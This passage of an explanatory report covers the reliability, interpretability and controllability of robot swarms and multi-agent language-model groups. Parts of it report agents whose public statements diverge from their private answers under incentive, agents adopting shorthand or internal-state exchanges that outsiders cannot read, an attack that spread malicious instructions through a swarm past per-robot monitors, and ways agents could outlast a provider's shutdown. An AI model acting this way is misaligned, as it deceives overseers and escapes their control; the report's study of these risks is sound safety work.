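| No slowing effect (for comparison) | 328 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s |
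| Two dead robots | 453 s |
| One robot with only its motors disabled | 879 s |
| Two robots with only their motors disabled | 1,279 s; the swarm reached the beacon in 6 of 10 runs |

Size makes the problem worse. A larger swarm is wider, so it has farther to go to leave a failed robot behind, and it also moves more slowly. Its width grows with the square root of the number of robots, and its speed falls in the same proportion, so the escape time grows in proportion to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds for each. Meanwhile, more robots means more frequent failures. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, and that the swarm can cope while no more than 10% have failed. If every failure is an anchor, those figures imply the following:

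| Robots | Average time between failures | Time to escape a failed robot | Failures during that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 min | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20 | 24 min | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 |
| 40 | 12 min | 59 min | 4.9 | 4 |
| 80 | 6 min | 117 min | 19.5 | 8 |

Doubling the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate but quadruples the number that build up. In Bjerknes and Winfield's full model, a swarm of 40 has only a 50% chance of staying functional. That estimate is uncertain because the eight-hour figure came from a study of other robots and the 10% limit from groups of ten. Still, one clear counterexample refutes the claim that every swarm is robust and can grow without limit.

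Tripling the robots' average time before failure raises the size at which the swarm is 90% reliable from 20 robots to 70. Bjerknes and Winfield also propose an "immune response", in which robots detect faulty neighbours and isolate them. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tries to predict gradual faults and fix them before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as waiting for a failure.

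Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms are robust, since most of the faults they considered did little harm. But both studies covered random faults in some of the robots, not a flaw in the program that all the robots share.

### From the laboratory to the harbour and the sky

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, propose ten questions for engineers to answer before deploying a swarm. The first four are whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether anyone could analyse a failure afterwards, and whether users can prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover three kinds of risk, with one question about each for the individual robot and one for the swarm. Hunt and Hauert apply the questions to 100 imaginary "bubblebots" that float in a harbour and light up to show pollution.

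| Risk | One robot | The swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | A seabird swallows it | The robots gather in one place and damage boats |
| Unsafe behaviour | A disturbed sensor makes it show the wrong colour | The group misses pollution or raises a false alarm |
| Security | An attacker reprograms it | An attacker adds robots that report false readings |

Pairing the questions is useful because an engineer who answers only the first in each pair could miss the second. But the checklist sets no pass marks, and an answer that looks harmless is only as reliable as the tests used to reach it.

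Few of those tests happen outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports that of 330 papers on swarms and groups of robots, only 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% involved flying more than three drones. The team's own tests included six flights with eight drones. Each drone repeatedly calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If two boxes overlapped, the drones took avoiding action.

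The eight drones avoided all collisions despite wind and satellite positioning errors. Each check took about half a second, mostly to send the message, so radio was a tighter limit than computing power. Collisions are unusually well suited to local checks because two drones can detect a coming collision between themselves, whereas no pair of robots can tell whether 10% of the swarm is standing still.

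Aviation rules require much stronger evidence of safety than a few successful flights. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, apply a target of less than one uncontrolled crash per 10 million flight hours to a search-and-rescue swarm. Because swarm software behaves too unpredictably to meet the strict standards for flight-critical systems, they would hold it to a lower standard and give each drone a separate monitor built to a higher one. The monitor could limit the drone's speed, make it land or send it home, and the other drones would take over its tasks. To meet the target, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.91% of the faults that endanger flight. This figure comes from a reliability model, and the team has not yet built or flown the system.

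### Parts that learn or use language

Some of these methods do not require the individual agents to be simple, so developers of language-model agents can use them too. They can set requirements for a whole group, ask Hunt and Hauert's paired questions, and deliberately break some agents to see how the rest respond. The robot experiments suggest that partial failures deserve special attention. An agent that crashes stops posting results, but one that keeps posting confident, wrong results may hold back every agent that relies on them.

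Proofs carry over much less well. Model checking requires a complete description of what a part can do in each state, which a person can write for the alpha algorithm but not for a language model. Parameterised verification assumes that all parts follow fixed templates, so a proof may no longer apply once robots start learning during use. AERoS does not cover learning. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest adding the machine-learning guidance they based it on, but that guidance covers systems that finish learning before use, not agents that keep adapting to one another.

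The reliability formulas are also likely to be too optimistic for copies of one language model, because they assume that parts fail independently. Monitors are more promising, provided that someone can define what they should catch, which is harder for misleading messages than for a drone's speed. Monitors also need to cover the whole group. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes an attack on robots assisted by language models, in which malicious instructions were spread across the swarm and every robot stayed within its own limits. Monitors on the individual robots missed the attack, but one that combined information from all the robots detected it and identified which ones were involved.

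## Whether a collective's workings can be understood

An engineer can predict that a group will split into two camps without knowing which change would prevent the split. To find that change, the engineer may need to understand the rule each part follows, the messages the parts exchange, and how rules and messages together produce the group's behaviour. Simple parts often have rules short enough to read. The rules of language-model agents are encoded in billions of parameters and are hard to read, but the agents usually exchange messages in plain language. In both kinds of collective, the hardest thing to explain is how the parts produce the group's behaviour.

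### How a ring of cells takes a vote

Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, studied a ring of 149 cells that had to determine whether more of them had started black or white. Each cell saw only itself and three neighbours on each side. That allows 128 possible views, so a list of 128 digits, one for each view, gives the whole rule for updating a cell. The ring succeeded if every cell turned the colour of the original majority.

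The obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority of its seven-cell neighbourhood, never worked in the team's tests because blocks of each colour formed and the boundaries between them didn't move. The team therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best of many candidate rules, then recombines and alters them. In 9 of 300 runs, it found rules that sent information over long distances. The best of these was right in 77.5% of tests that started with nearly equal numbers of each colour.

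Reading this rule's 128 digits does not show how it works. Crutchfield and colleagues compare it to studying how a pocket calculator finds square roots by following the electrons in its circuits. They instead drew the ring's history as a picture, with one row per step, and filtered out the regions with a regular pattern, leaving only the boundaries between regions. These boundaries move at steady speeds and change when they collide, so the researchers called them particles.

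Under the best rule, black and white regions form within a few steps. A boundary with black on its left and white on its right stays still. Where white is on the left and black on the right, a checkerboard appears between them and spreads into both at one cell per step.

Suppose a ring of 100 cells has one white region of 40 cells and one black region of 60. After 40 steps, the checkerboard has covered all the white cells, and 20 black cells remain. The collision at the far edge of the white region creates a new boundary that moves at three cells per step and turns the cells behind it black. The checkerboard's other edge is 80 cells ahead and still moving at one cell per step, so the new boundary catches it after another 40 steps, leaving the ring entirely black, which is correct. The relative sizes of the two regions determined which boundaries met first, although no cell counted anything.

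The particles also explain mistakes. In a similar rule from another run, the boundaries moved at unequal speeds. In one test, a black region of 85 cells lost to a white region of 64 because one boundary crossed the black region in about 85 steps, while another took about 103 to cross the white region.

To check the explanation, the team simulated only the particles and their collisions. The simulation predicted 77.5% accuracy for the best rule, exactly as measured. For five of that rule's ancestors, the predictions were off by 0 to 5.6 percentage points. However, the team had to tell the simulation how often each particle appeared, which they could not read off the list of digits.

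A striking pattern may also have no effect on accuracy. The checkerboard first appeared in an ancestral rule from the eighth generation, and when the team altered that rule to stop it spreading, accuracy did not change. Stopping the checkerboard in an ancestral rule from the seventeenth generation cut accuracy from 59.5% to 54%. Watching the cells would not have revealed that the pattern affected accuracy only in the later rule.

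### Rules made of logic gates

Neural cellular automata are harder to understand, because each cell's rule is a trained network with thousands of parameters or more. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with a circuit of logic gates. Each gate turns two inputs, both 0 or 1, into one output using one of 16 possible functions, such as AND or OR. During training, a gate holds a probability for each function, so that it can be adjusted in small steps. Afterwards, the gate keeps only the most likely function.

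Researchers at Google trained a circuit that reproduced Conway's Game of Life perfectly with 336 active gates. The rule of Life fits in a sentence, so people may be able to inspect every gate in a circuit and still miss the simple idea behind it. A circuit that grew the outline of a lizard had 577 active gates. A checkerboard circuit had 22, which the researchers reduced to five by removing gates that did not affect the output.

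Anyone can work out by hand what five gates do, but it is harder to predict from them how the whole grid will behave. The checkerboard spread from bottom left to top right, although nothing in the design favoured a direction. It also repaired itself after damage and filled a larger grid than the one used in training. The gates describe what one cell does in one step, while these behaviours involve hundreds of cells over many steps. A patient reader might derive them from five gates, but running the grid is much quicker, and tracing 577 gates by hand would be impractical.

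So far, this kind of readability is limited to small tasks. Miotti and colleagues report that training becomes numerically unstable and that the method remains difficult to scale up. *A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation* (2025) adds that the method mainly suits regular grids and makes even basic arithmetic hard to express. By comparison, the neural cellular automaton that solved nearly half of the ARC puzzles had 3.5 million parameters.

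### The Flag Game

Language-model groups in ordinary use are hard to study because nobody controls what each agent knows. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) introduces a test in which the experimenter does control this. The program secretly picks one of 28 national flags. Each agent sees one-sixteenth of the flag's area and must name the country. Some pieces are enough to identify the country, while others fit many flags.

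The agents communicate in one of three ways:

- In the pairwise game, one random agent at a time sends its guess to another, usually with a one-sentence reason. Each agent remembers the last eight messages it received.
- In the broadcast game, all the agents announce their guesses in each round and see everyone else's.
- In the manager game, an extra agent that never sees the flag reads the others' reports and gives the group's answer.

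The choice of model alone did not explain the results. In groups of eight, GPT-4o agents did better than GPT-5.4 agents in the pairwise game but worse in the broadcast game. GPT-5.4 was the better manager, with 57% of answers right compared with about 48% for GPT-4o.

Pavlova and Tanaka then ran the pairwise game with 4 to 128 GPT-4o agents. Accuracy, meaning the average share of agents that ended with the right country, peaked at 16 agents. The table shows how the games ended. A consensus means that at least 85% of agents named the same country. A group is polarised if it has no consensus and at least two countries have 25% support each. The remaining games ended with more scattered answers. The ranges show how the results vary under stricter and looser definitions.

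| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Small groups often agreed on a wrong answer. Large groups almost never did, but they often split between the correct country and a plausible alternative. For example, when the flag was French, a group of four lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical stripes.

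Each row comes from about 40 games, so the fall in correct consensus between 16 and 128 agents is only about five games. The change from false agreement to polarisation is much larger and therefore more convincing. Pavlova and Tanaka suggest that polarisation may be the less dangerous failure, because some agents still hold the right answer. But an operator who does not know the answer would have to work out which group to believe.

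### Finding the agent that matters

To explain individual games, Pavlova and Tanaka borrowed a technique from research on neural networks, in which researchers change one internal value, hold everything else fixed and see how the output changes. Here they changed what one agent saw. Before doing so, they predicted each agent's influence:

influence = accuracy gain × closeness

The accuracy gain is how much more often the agent, working alone, names the right country when it has a better piece of the flag. Closeness measures how quickly information from that agent could reach the others, directly or through intermediaries. It is the number of agents in the group divided by the number of messages sent by the time the information could reach another agent, averaged over all the other agents. In a group of four, suppose one agent's information could reach the others by the second, fourth and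 eighth messages. Its closeness is (4/2 + 4/4 + 4/8) / 3, or about 1.17. If the better piece raises its accuracy from 0% to 100%, its influence is also about 1.17.

The test used the German flag and eight agents, two of which already had good evidence. Without any changes, 25% of the group ended up answering "Germany". The researchers then gave each agent in turn a piece that had led a lone agent to answer "Germany" ten times out of ten, and they kept the order of speakers and listeners the same.

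| Agent | Predicted influence | Improvement in group accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A4 | 1.81 | 75 |
| A7 | 1.19 | 63 |
| A2 | 1.01 | 13 |
| A6 | 0.64 | 13 |
| A0 | 0.47 | 50 |
| A3 | 0.46 | 13 |
| A1 and A5 | 0 | 0 |

The score identified the two most influential agents but ranked A0 fifth, although A0 had the third-largest effect. Each improvement comes from a single game, so some of the mismatch may be due to chance. The score also counts only opportunities to pass information on, not whether listeners believe it.

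The technique becomes less useful as groups grow. When the researchers replaced the evidence seen by one-eighth of the agents, accuracy improved by an average of 40% in groups of 8 (one agent changed) but only about 17% in groups of 128 (16 agents changed). When a large group makes a mistake, there may therefore be no single agent responsible for it.

### Agents that hold firm and agents that copy

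For larger groups, Pavlova and Tanaka use a statistical model that leaves out who said what to whom. It allows only two answers, the true country and one rival. Some agents have evidence that settles the question in favor of the true country, others have evidence that seems to settle it in favor of the rival, and neither group changes its answer. The rest have ambiguous evidence and copy what they hear.

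If each agent has a chance t of holding firm for the truth, the chance that a group of N has no such agent is (1 − t)ᴺ. The same formula applies to the rival. In one of the paper's examples, about 29% of agents hold firm for the truth and 16% for the rival, which gives the following chances:

| Agents | Firm agents on both sides | Only for the truth | Only for the rival | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
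| 4 | 34% | 41% | 16% | 9% |
| 8 | 69% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 16 | 93% | 6% | under 1% | under 1% |

If a group has no firm agents, it drifts to one answer partly by luck. If its only firm agents back the rival answer, it ends up wrong. Both outcomes become rare as groups grow, but large groups nearly always have firm agents on both sides, which prevents complete agreement. If the other agents copy both answers equally readily, the group in this example settles at about 65% for the truth and 35% for the rival.

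A separate test partly supports the assumption that some agents hold firm. The researchers gave single agents a piece that fitted only one country and invented messages naming another. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to the right answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to give way as the messages accumulated.

The model explains the change from false consensus to polarisation better than it explains the peak in accuracy. In the model, accuracy doesn't peak when the mix of evidence is fixed, as in the example above. It peaks only when the researchers use the evidence measured in their games, and then at 32 agents, not 16. The researchers also chose two of the model's settings because the results resembled the experiment, so the resemblance is weak support for the model.

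Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying the results directly to deployed swarms. The trends could change with the flags, the prompts, the form of the agents' memory or the rules of communication. In the broadcast game, prompts that told agents to give others' guesses more weight raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. Most of the runs also used only two models.

### Are messages easier to read than activations?

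People can read the messages that language models send each other in English, but a neural network's activations, the numbers that pass between its artificial neurons, have no obvious meaning. This is perhaps the best argument that groups of language models are easier to understand than one large model. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a game in which players could attack or hold back. One Claude Sonnet agent wrote in its private notes that it was holding back to signal cooperation. When the agents could talk to each other, their notes shifted to discussing reassurance and the danger of betraying an established pattern.

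A collective's records can be too long for people to read in full, even when each message is understandable. Agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts find the decisive mistake in each of 184 failed tasks. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. Language models were much less reliable, and the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

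Messages also leave out much of what an investigator needs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, repeated the exercise on 220 other failures, with records of everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. A language model working from the full records identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to records that mix messages, tool results and data dependencies, and proposes turning these records into a diagram of causes.

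In the study by Chen and colleagues, the language model found the decisive step in 29.6% of the failures of a single agent that wrote software, and in about 31% of the failures of the two groups. The systems had different tasks, which limits the comparison, but the results give no sign that the groups' records were harder to follow. Single agents also leave readable records, so groups should be compared with those records and not only with activations.

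### Shorthand

Reasoning in plain language takes language models many tokens, which gives developers a reason to move away from it. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) asked language models to invent compact symbolic languages for reasoning. They kept the versions that led to correct answers with the fewest tokens and had the models refine them over several generations. The resulting languages needed three to six times fewer generated tokens than ordinary written reasoning, with similar accuracy. Each came with a written list of symbols and rules, so a person could learn it, but the selection process did not reward languages for being easy to learn.

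A similar change may happen without a researcher asking for it. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes an agent that criticised English as wasteful and proposed a language of 256 basic symbols on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Other agents soon adopted it. This is a single anecdote, and the agent's owner could have suggested the idea.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that agents in some recent systems pass one another a model's stored internal calculations instead of text. Outsiders can't read these exchanges, so the group loses its main advantage over a single network.

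### Agreement in public

A message may be clear and still misrepresent the sender's judgement. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents debated decisions such as whether to submit a research paper early. At each turn, an agent gave a public statement and a private answer that it was told the other agent would never see. Without added pressure, the statement and the private answer supported different sides about 3% of the time. When one agent had something to gain by agreeing with the other, such as support for a future grant, this rose to about 40% for that agent. This rate was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

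The researchers do not treat the confidential answers as the agents' true beliefs, since the public and confidential answers both respond to a prompt. Still, the results show that someone who read only the public debate would often get the agent's position wrong. Agents may also hold information back. In the simulated markets of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), traders' private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public messages averaged 40.

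Agents can misread one another too. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 480 workplace and policy cases in which they had to approve, block or refer a request. Each agent first decided alone, then saw vague comments that seemed to come from its peers and decided again. Accuracy fell in all nine models tested, by 13 to 48 percentage points. In the worst-affected model, at least three agents were correct at first and at most one was correct afterwards in 47% of cases. The agents were also often wrong about what the others had privately decided.

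The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so the experiment does not show how often real agents would mislead one another in this way. When the researchers showed agents the others' original decisions, most models reversed more than 80% of the mistakes they had made after reading the comments, although Llama 3.1 8B reversed only 62%. This suggests that an operator could record each agent's judgement before discussion begins and compare it with the group's later statements.

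## Whether a collective can be steered and stopped

An operator who sees a group heading for a bad result needs a way to redirect it or switch it off. Both are harder when no member is critical, which is also what helps a swarm survive damage. The operator has no obvious member to give orders to, and disabling one achieves little. In Bjerknes and Winfield's beacon experiment, ten robots did a job that needed at least five, so stopping them by destroying robots would have meant destroying six.

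An operator could instead command every robot directly, but the swarm would be only as reliable as the operator and the radio link. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (2017), Crandall, Anderson and colleagues call such an operator a potential single point of failure. They simulated 100 robots choosing a new base much as honeybees choose a nest. In eight of ten environments, most of the robots settled at the best site. In the other two, fewer than 10% did, because a fairly good site lay near the old base and the best one lay beyond traps and obstacles. A person with a map could have helped the robots reach the best site.

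Crandall and colleagues propose shared control, in which the swarm treats the operator's input as one more piece of information. For example, an operator might learn of a coming threat to the base that the robots cannot sense, and place a virtual beacon to draw them away. If the beacon's pull is too strong, the robots search only near it and miss a better site that is also safe. If the pull is too weak, they may choose an attractive site inside the threatened area. The team expects fault tolerance to fall as the operator's influence grows, but did not measure the trade-off.

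### Steering from inside the group

A few members can lead a group even if the others do not know who they are. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, simulated animals that move by rules much like those of boids. Some of the animals also have a preferred direction, such as the way to food. An informed animal combines the two influences at each step:

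new direction = social direction + w × preferred direction

Each direction is an arrow of length 1, and w sets how much the animal's own preference counts. Suppose the neighbours draw an informed animal north, but it prefers east. It heads 27 degrees east of north if w is 0.5, 45 degrees if w is 1, and 63 degrees if w is 2.

The larger the group, the smaller the share of informed animals needed to guide it with a given accuracy. In real honeybee swarms, about 5% of the bees can guide the rest to a new nest. A stronger preference among the informed animals can make the group more accurate but also more likely to split, as happened with five informed animals in a group of 50.

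The team then gave two sets of informed animals different goals. When the goals were far enough apart, a group of 100 tended to follow a set of six informed animals over a set of five. When the two sets were the same size, the group picked a direction at random.

An operator could steer a large swarm through a few robots without reprogramming the others. An intruder could do the same, and if the operator controlled five robots, six hostile ones might outweigh them. If the operator responded by steering more forcefully, the swarm could split, leaving part of it beyond the operator's influence.

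Halloy and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots into Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-Organized Choices*, tested this kind of influence on real animals. They covered small robots in cockroach-scented paper and put them in an arena with cockroaches and two shelters. Cockroaches stay longer in a shelter with more companions, so they usually gather in one. When the shelters were identical, groups of 12 cockroaches and 4 robots clearly chose one in 28 of 30 trials.

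Cockroaches prefer the dark. Given two shelters, groups without robots chose the lighter one in only 27% of the trials in which they settled on a shelter. Adding robots programmed to prefer light raised the figure to 61%. In the other 39%, the cockroaches drew the robots into the darker shelter, because the robots also responded to the presence of others.

An operator whose robots respond to the group can influence it but not command it. An intruder's robots might not yield to the group, like the agents with fixed opinions that shifted groups of language models to their view, though the cockroach experiment did not test this. The cockroaches accepted the robots largely because they carried a scent the researchers had taken from other cockroaches. A group has little protection against intruders if it recognizes its members by a sign that outsiders can copy.

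### Steering and hijacking trained cells

People can also steer grids of neural cells. In *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022) trained a grid along with a small second network that turns a goal, such as "move left", into a list of numbers. At each step, the system adds these numbers to the internal state of every living cell. The cells formed a salamander that moved in four directions or stayed still on request. After training on a 64 × 64 grid, the system followed a person's changing directions for thousands of steps on a 192 × 192 grid.

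The salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape when each cell had a 75% chance of updating at each step. When the chance was 25% to 50%, it moved only slightly and lost some of its shape. Different cells missed each step, so every cell still received the signal from time to time, and the test does not show that a fixed minority of cells could lead the others. The method depends on a signal to the whole grid, and whoever sets that signal can control the salamander.

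In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) tested whether a few hostile cells could control a collective. They used a grid whose cells exchange messages until they converge on a classification of the handwritten digit they form. Without changing those cells' network, they trained a second kind of cell to make the others classify every digit as an eight. The hostile cells made up 10% of the grid in training, but 1% was often enough to change the classification. Training them took about a hundredth as many steps as training the original grid. Most, but not all, of the grids returned to the right classification once the researchers removed the hostile cells.

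A grid that grew a picture of a lizard resisted much better. When 10% of its cells were hostile, they sometimes removed the tail but could not turn the lizard red. The researchers had to make 60% of the cells hostile to change the colour, and even then the picture became unstable.

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the digit cells are easier to fool because they must respond to distant changes. If someone turns a 1 into a 7 by adding a stroke at the top, cells near the bottom must change their answer even though nothing near them has changed. The lizard's cells never have to do this. If this is right, a group that readily accepts corrections will also be easier to deceive, though a comparison of two grids is limited evidence for such a general rule.

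The hostile cells in those experiments stayed where the researchers put them. Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata*, trained hostile cells that could also spread. A block of four, placed at random inside the lizard, replaced all the original cells and turned the lizard red. Removing the hostile cells at that point would not restore the lizard, because none of its original cells would be left.

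Spreading cells can also make repairs. In another test, a block of nine cells took over and stabilized a lizard that would otherwise have decayed. Engineers or attackers could use the same principle to send a software update through a swarm from a single robot.

### Three drones and one traitor

To stop safely, the working members of a group may need to agree on whether they have received an order to stop. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out how many traitors a group of generals besieging a city can tolerate and still be sure of agreeing. The argument applies equally to drones.

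Suppose a lead drone sends an order, either "return" or "continue", to drones A and B, which then tell each other what they heard. One of the three may be a traitor. Loyal followers must do the same thing, and if the lead drone is loyal, they must obey it. Each drone knows who sent a message, but cannot prove to another drone what the message said. Consider two situations:

1. The lead drone is loyal and orders both followers to return. B is a traitor and tells A that the order was to continue.
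2. The lead drone is a traitor. It tells A to return and B to continue, and B truthfully reports this to A.

A receives the same messages in both situations, so it must act the same way in both. It has to return in the first, because the lead drone is loyal, so it must also return in the second. But in the second, B has been told to continue and cannot rule out that the lead drone is loyal and A is lying, so B must continue. The two loyal drones then do different things, and no procedure can prevent it.

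A fourth drone solves the problem. If the lead drone is loyal and one of the three followers is a traitor, each loyal follower hears the true order twice, once from the lead drone and once from the other loyal follower, so the true order wins a majority vote. If the lead drone is the traitor, the three loyal followers exchange what they heard, end up with the same three reports and reach the same decision.

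In general, agreement among n members with f traitors requires n to be at least 3f + 1, so a group of 100 can tolerate 33. The basic method also needs every member to contact every other directly, and the number of messages grows quickly:

| Traitors | Members needed | Messages to agree on one order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 |

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit. In the first situation, B could not invent an order to continue, because it could not produce the lead drone's signature. In the second, A and B could compare two contradictory signed orders, conclude that the lead drone was a traitor and follow an agreed default, such as returning to base.

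Signatures don't help if an intruder steals the operator's key, because the loyal drones would then agree to obey the intruder. The unsigned method is also weak when the drones run copies of one program, because a shared flaw could make far more than a third of them faulty at once.

### When an operator should wait

Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Human Control of Robotic Swarms* lists three ways for a person to influence a swarm: through a few leaders, through the rules that members follow, or through the environment. Leaders need few radio links, but rival leaders may outweigh them. A change to a shared rule or setting can affect every robot, and so can a mistake in that change. Changing the environment, as with the beacon, doesn't alter the robots' program, but it is hard to judge how strongly it influences them.

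Timing matters whichever method an operator uses. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots in a search for 40 targets. The operators could stop the robots, send them in a new direction, or turn on a rule that kept them together but not too close.

Each robot misjudged a new direction by a random amount, then repeatedly averaged its heading with those of its neighbours. If the errors are independent, averaging across all 40 robots cuts the typical error to about a sixth. But each new command introduces new errors, so an operator who keeps correcting the swarm may keep it from settling on a direction.

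Every participant searched under three conditions. In two of them, the picture on the screen was ten seconds old, and commands took another ten seconds to reach the robots. In one of those two, the screen also showed the robots' predicted positions. The last column gives λ₂, the measure of connectedness that the shape-recognising robots used. Higher values mean a better-connected swarm.

| Condition | Targets found | Commands given | Connectedness |
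|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

The delay led people to give fewer commands, and the swarm held together better, but people found fewer targets. With the prediction, they found almost as many targets as without a delay while giving about a third fewer commands. The results support giving a swarm time to settle, but not slowing the radio link.

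Walker and colleagues call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while "neglect benevolence". *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that this benefit exists for a class of mathematical models and shows how to calculate the best time for a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment which found that people can learn to give commands close to the best time, and that suitable displays can help them.

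Waiting is useful for steering but can be dangerous in an emergency. With the delays in Walker's study, even an operator who reacted instantly would be 20 seconds late. In that time, the simulated robots, moving at half a metre per second, would travel 10 metres, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 400 metres.

### Armed drone swarms

In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca notes that a person can take responsibility for a swarm's high-risk decisions, but describes meaningful human control of swarms as a significant unsolved challenge. For weapons, "meaningful human control" usually means that people understand an attack well enough to judge it and can still prevent it.

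A person could provide such control by approving every strike. Suppose each of 100 drones proposes a target every ten minutes and a careful decision takes 30 seconds. Each round of proposals would take 50 minutes to review, enough to keep five people busy without a break. With fewer people, the drones would have to wait or the checks would be rushed. A single command to the whole swarm takes no more effort for 100 drones than for ten, but the person giving it does not judge each target.

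The other way is for people to set limits in advance and keep the power to recall the swarm. Recall depends on the radio link, which an enemy will probably try to jam. Having the drones return when they lose contact is safer for civilians, but it lets the enemy defeat the mission by jamming. Armed forces therefore have an obvious reason to prefer drones that carry on, even though nobody can then call them back. A compromise is to let the drones attack only within a fixed area and before a fixed time, much as Drexler's services have bounded tasks. Even then, conditions inside the area could change after the operator set the limits, for example if civilians arrived.

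Governments have begun working on rules for weapons of this kind. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that on 21 November the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Decisions required consensus, and some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones countries could regulate instead.

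According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the agreement "watered-down" and warned that armed forces are already using the technology.

A requirement for human control of swarms would mean little unless its drafters also specified what a person must approve and what the drones must do when they lose contact. Otherwise, a country could claim to meet the requirement by having one person launch hundreds of drones that nobody could recall.

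### Agents on one company's computers

Language-model agents can be much easier to stop. If one provider runs the model that chooses every agent's next action, it can stop them all from choosing new actions by refusing their requests, however decentralised their coordination is. The provider could also change every agent's instructions at once, whereas correcting individual agents has less effect as a group grows.

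| | Drone swarm | Agents on one provider's computers | Agents on many providers' computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of stopping it | An order that each drone must receive and accept | The provider refuses requests to the model | Each provider must act separately |
| Main obstacle | Jamming, damaged radios or a stolen key | Noticing the problem and identifying the agents | A provider that is slow or unwilling to act |
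| Limit if nobody intervenes | Batteries run out | Spending limits, if the owner set any | Separate spending limits, if any |
| What may remain | Armed drones on the ground | Programs the agents have already started elsewhere | The same programs, and any agents still running |

Such a switch works only if someone decides to use it. A provider may serve thousands of customers, and agents working together may use many accounts. Shutting down the model would stop them all, but it would also interrupt everyone else's work, so the provider has a reason to hesitate. Stopping the agents does not undo what they have already done. They may have sent messages, changed passwords or started programs on other computers, and those programs can keep running without the model.

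A provider loses the ability to switch off the agents if they can move to other computers. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose parameters are public, so agents built on such a model could keep running on computers that no provider controls. To stop the patchwork of agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe, different companies would have to identify the members and act together.

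Developers who want to be able to stop a group of agents could let the agents coordinate freely but run them all on computers that one authority controls. This would make the group somewhat less robust, since a fault in those computers or an attack on them could also stop the whole group.

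## Whether well-behaved members make a well-behaved group

Agents that each behave well can still produce bad results together, so operators may need to steer or stop a group even when its members are good. In the imagined restaurant bookings, each assistant served its own user well, but together they filled every table in town. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then computer scientists at NASA, studied how a designer could prevent such conflicts by choosing the rewards from which members learn. Their theory covers both simple and capable members, provided that they act to raise their rewards.

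### Paying members for their effect on the total

Suppose n programs share a server, and every extra user slows it down, so that each one gains exp(−n/5). Together they gain:

total = n × exp(−n/5)

| Users | Gain for each user | Total | Change made by the last user to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.80 | +0.15 |
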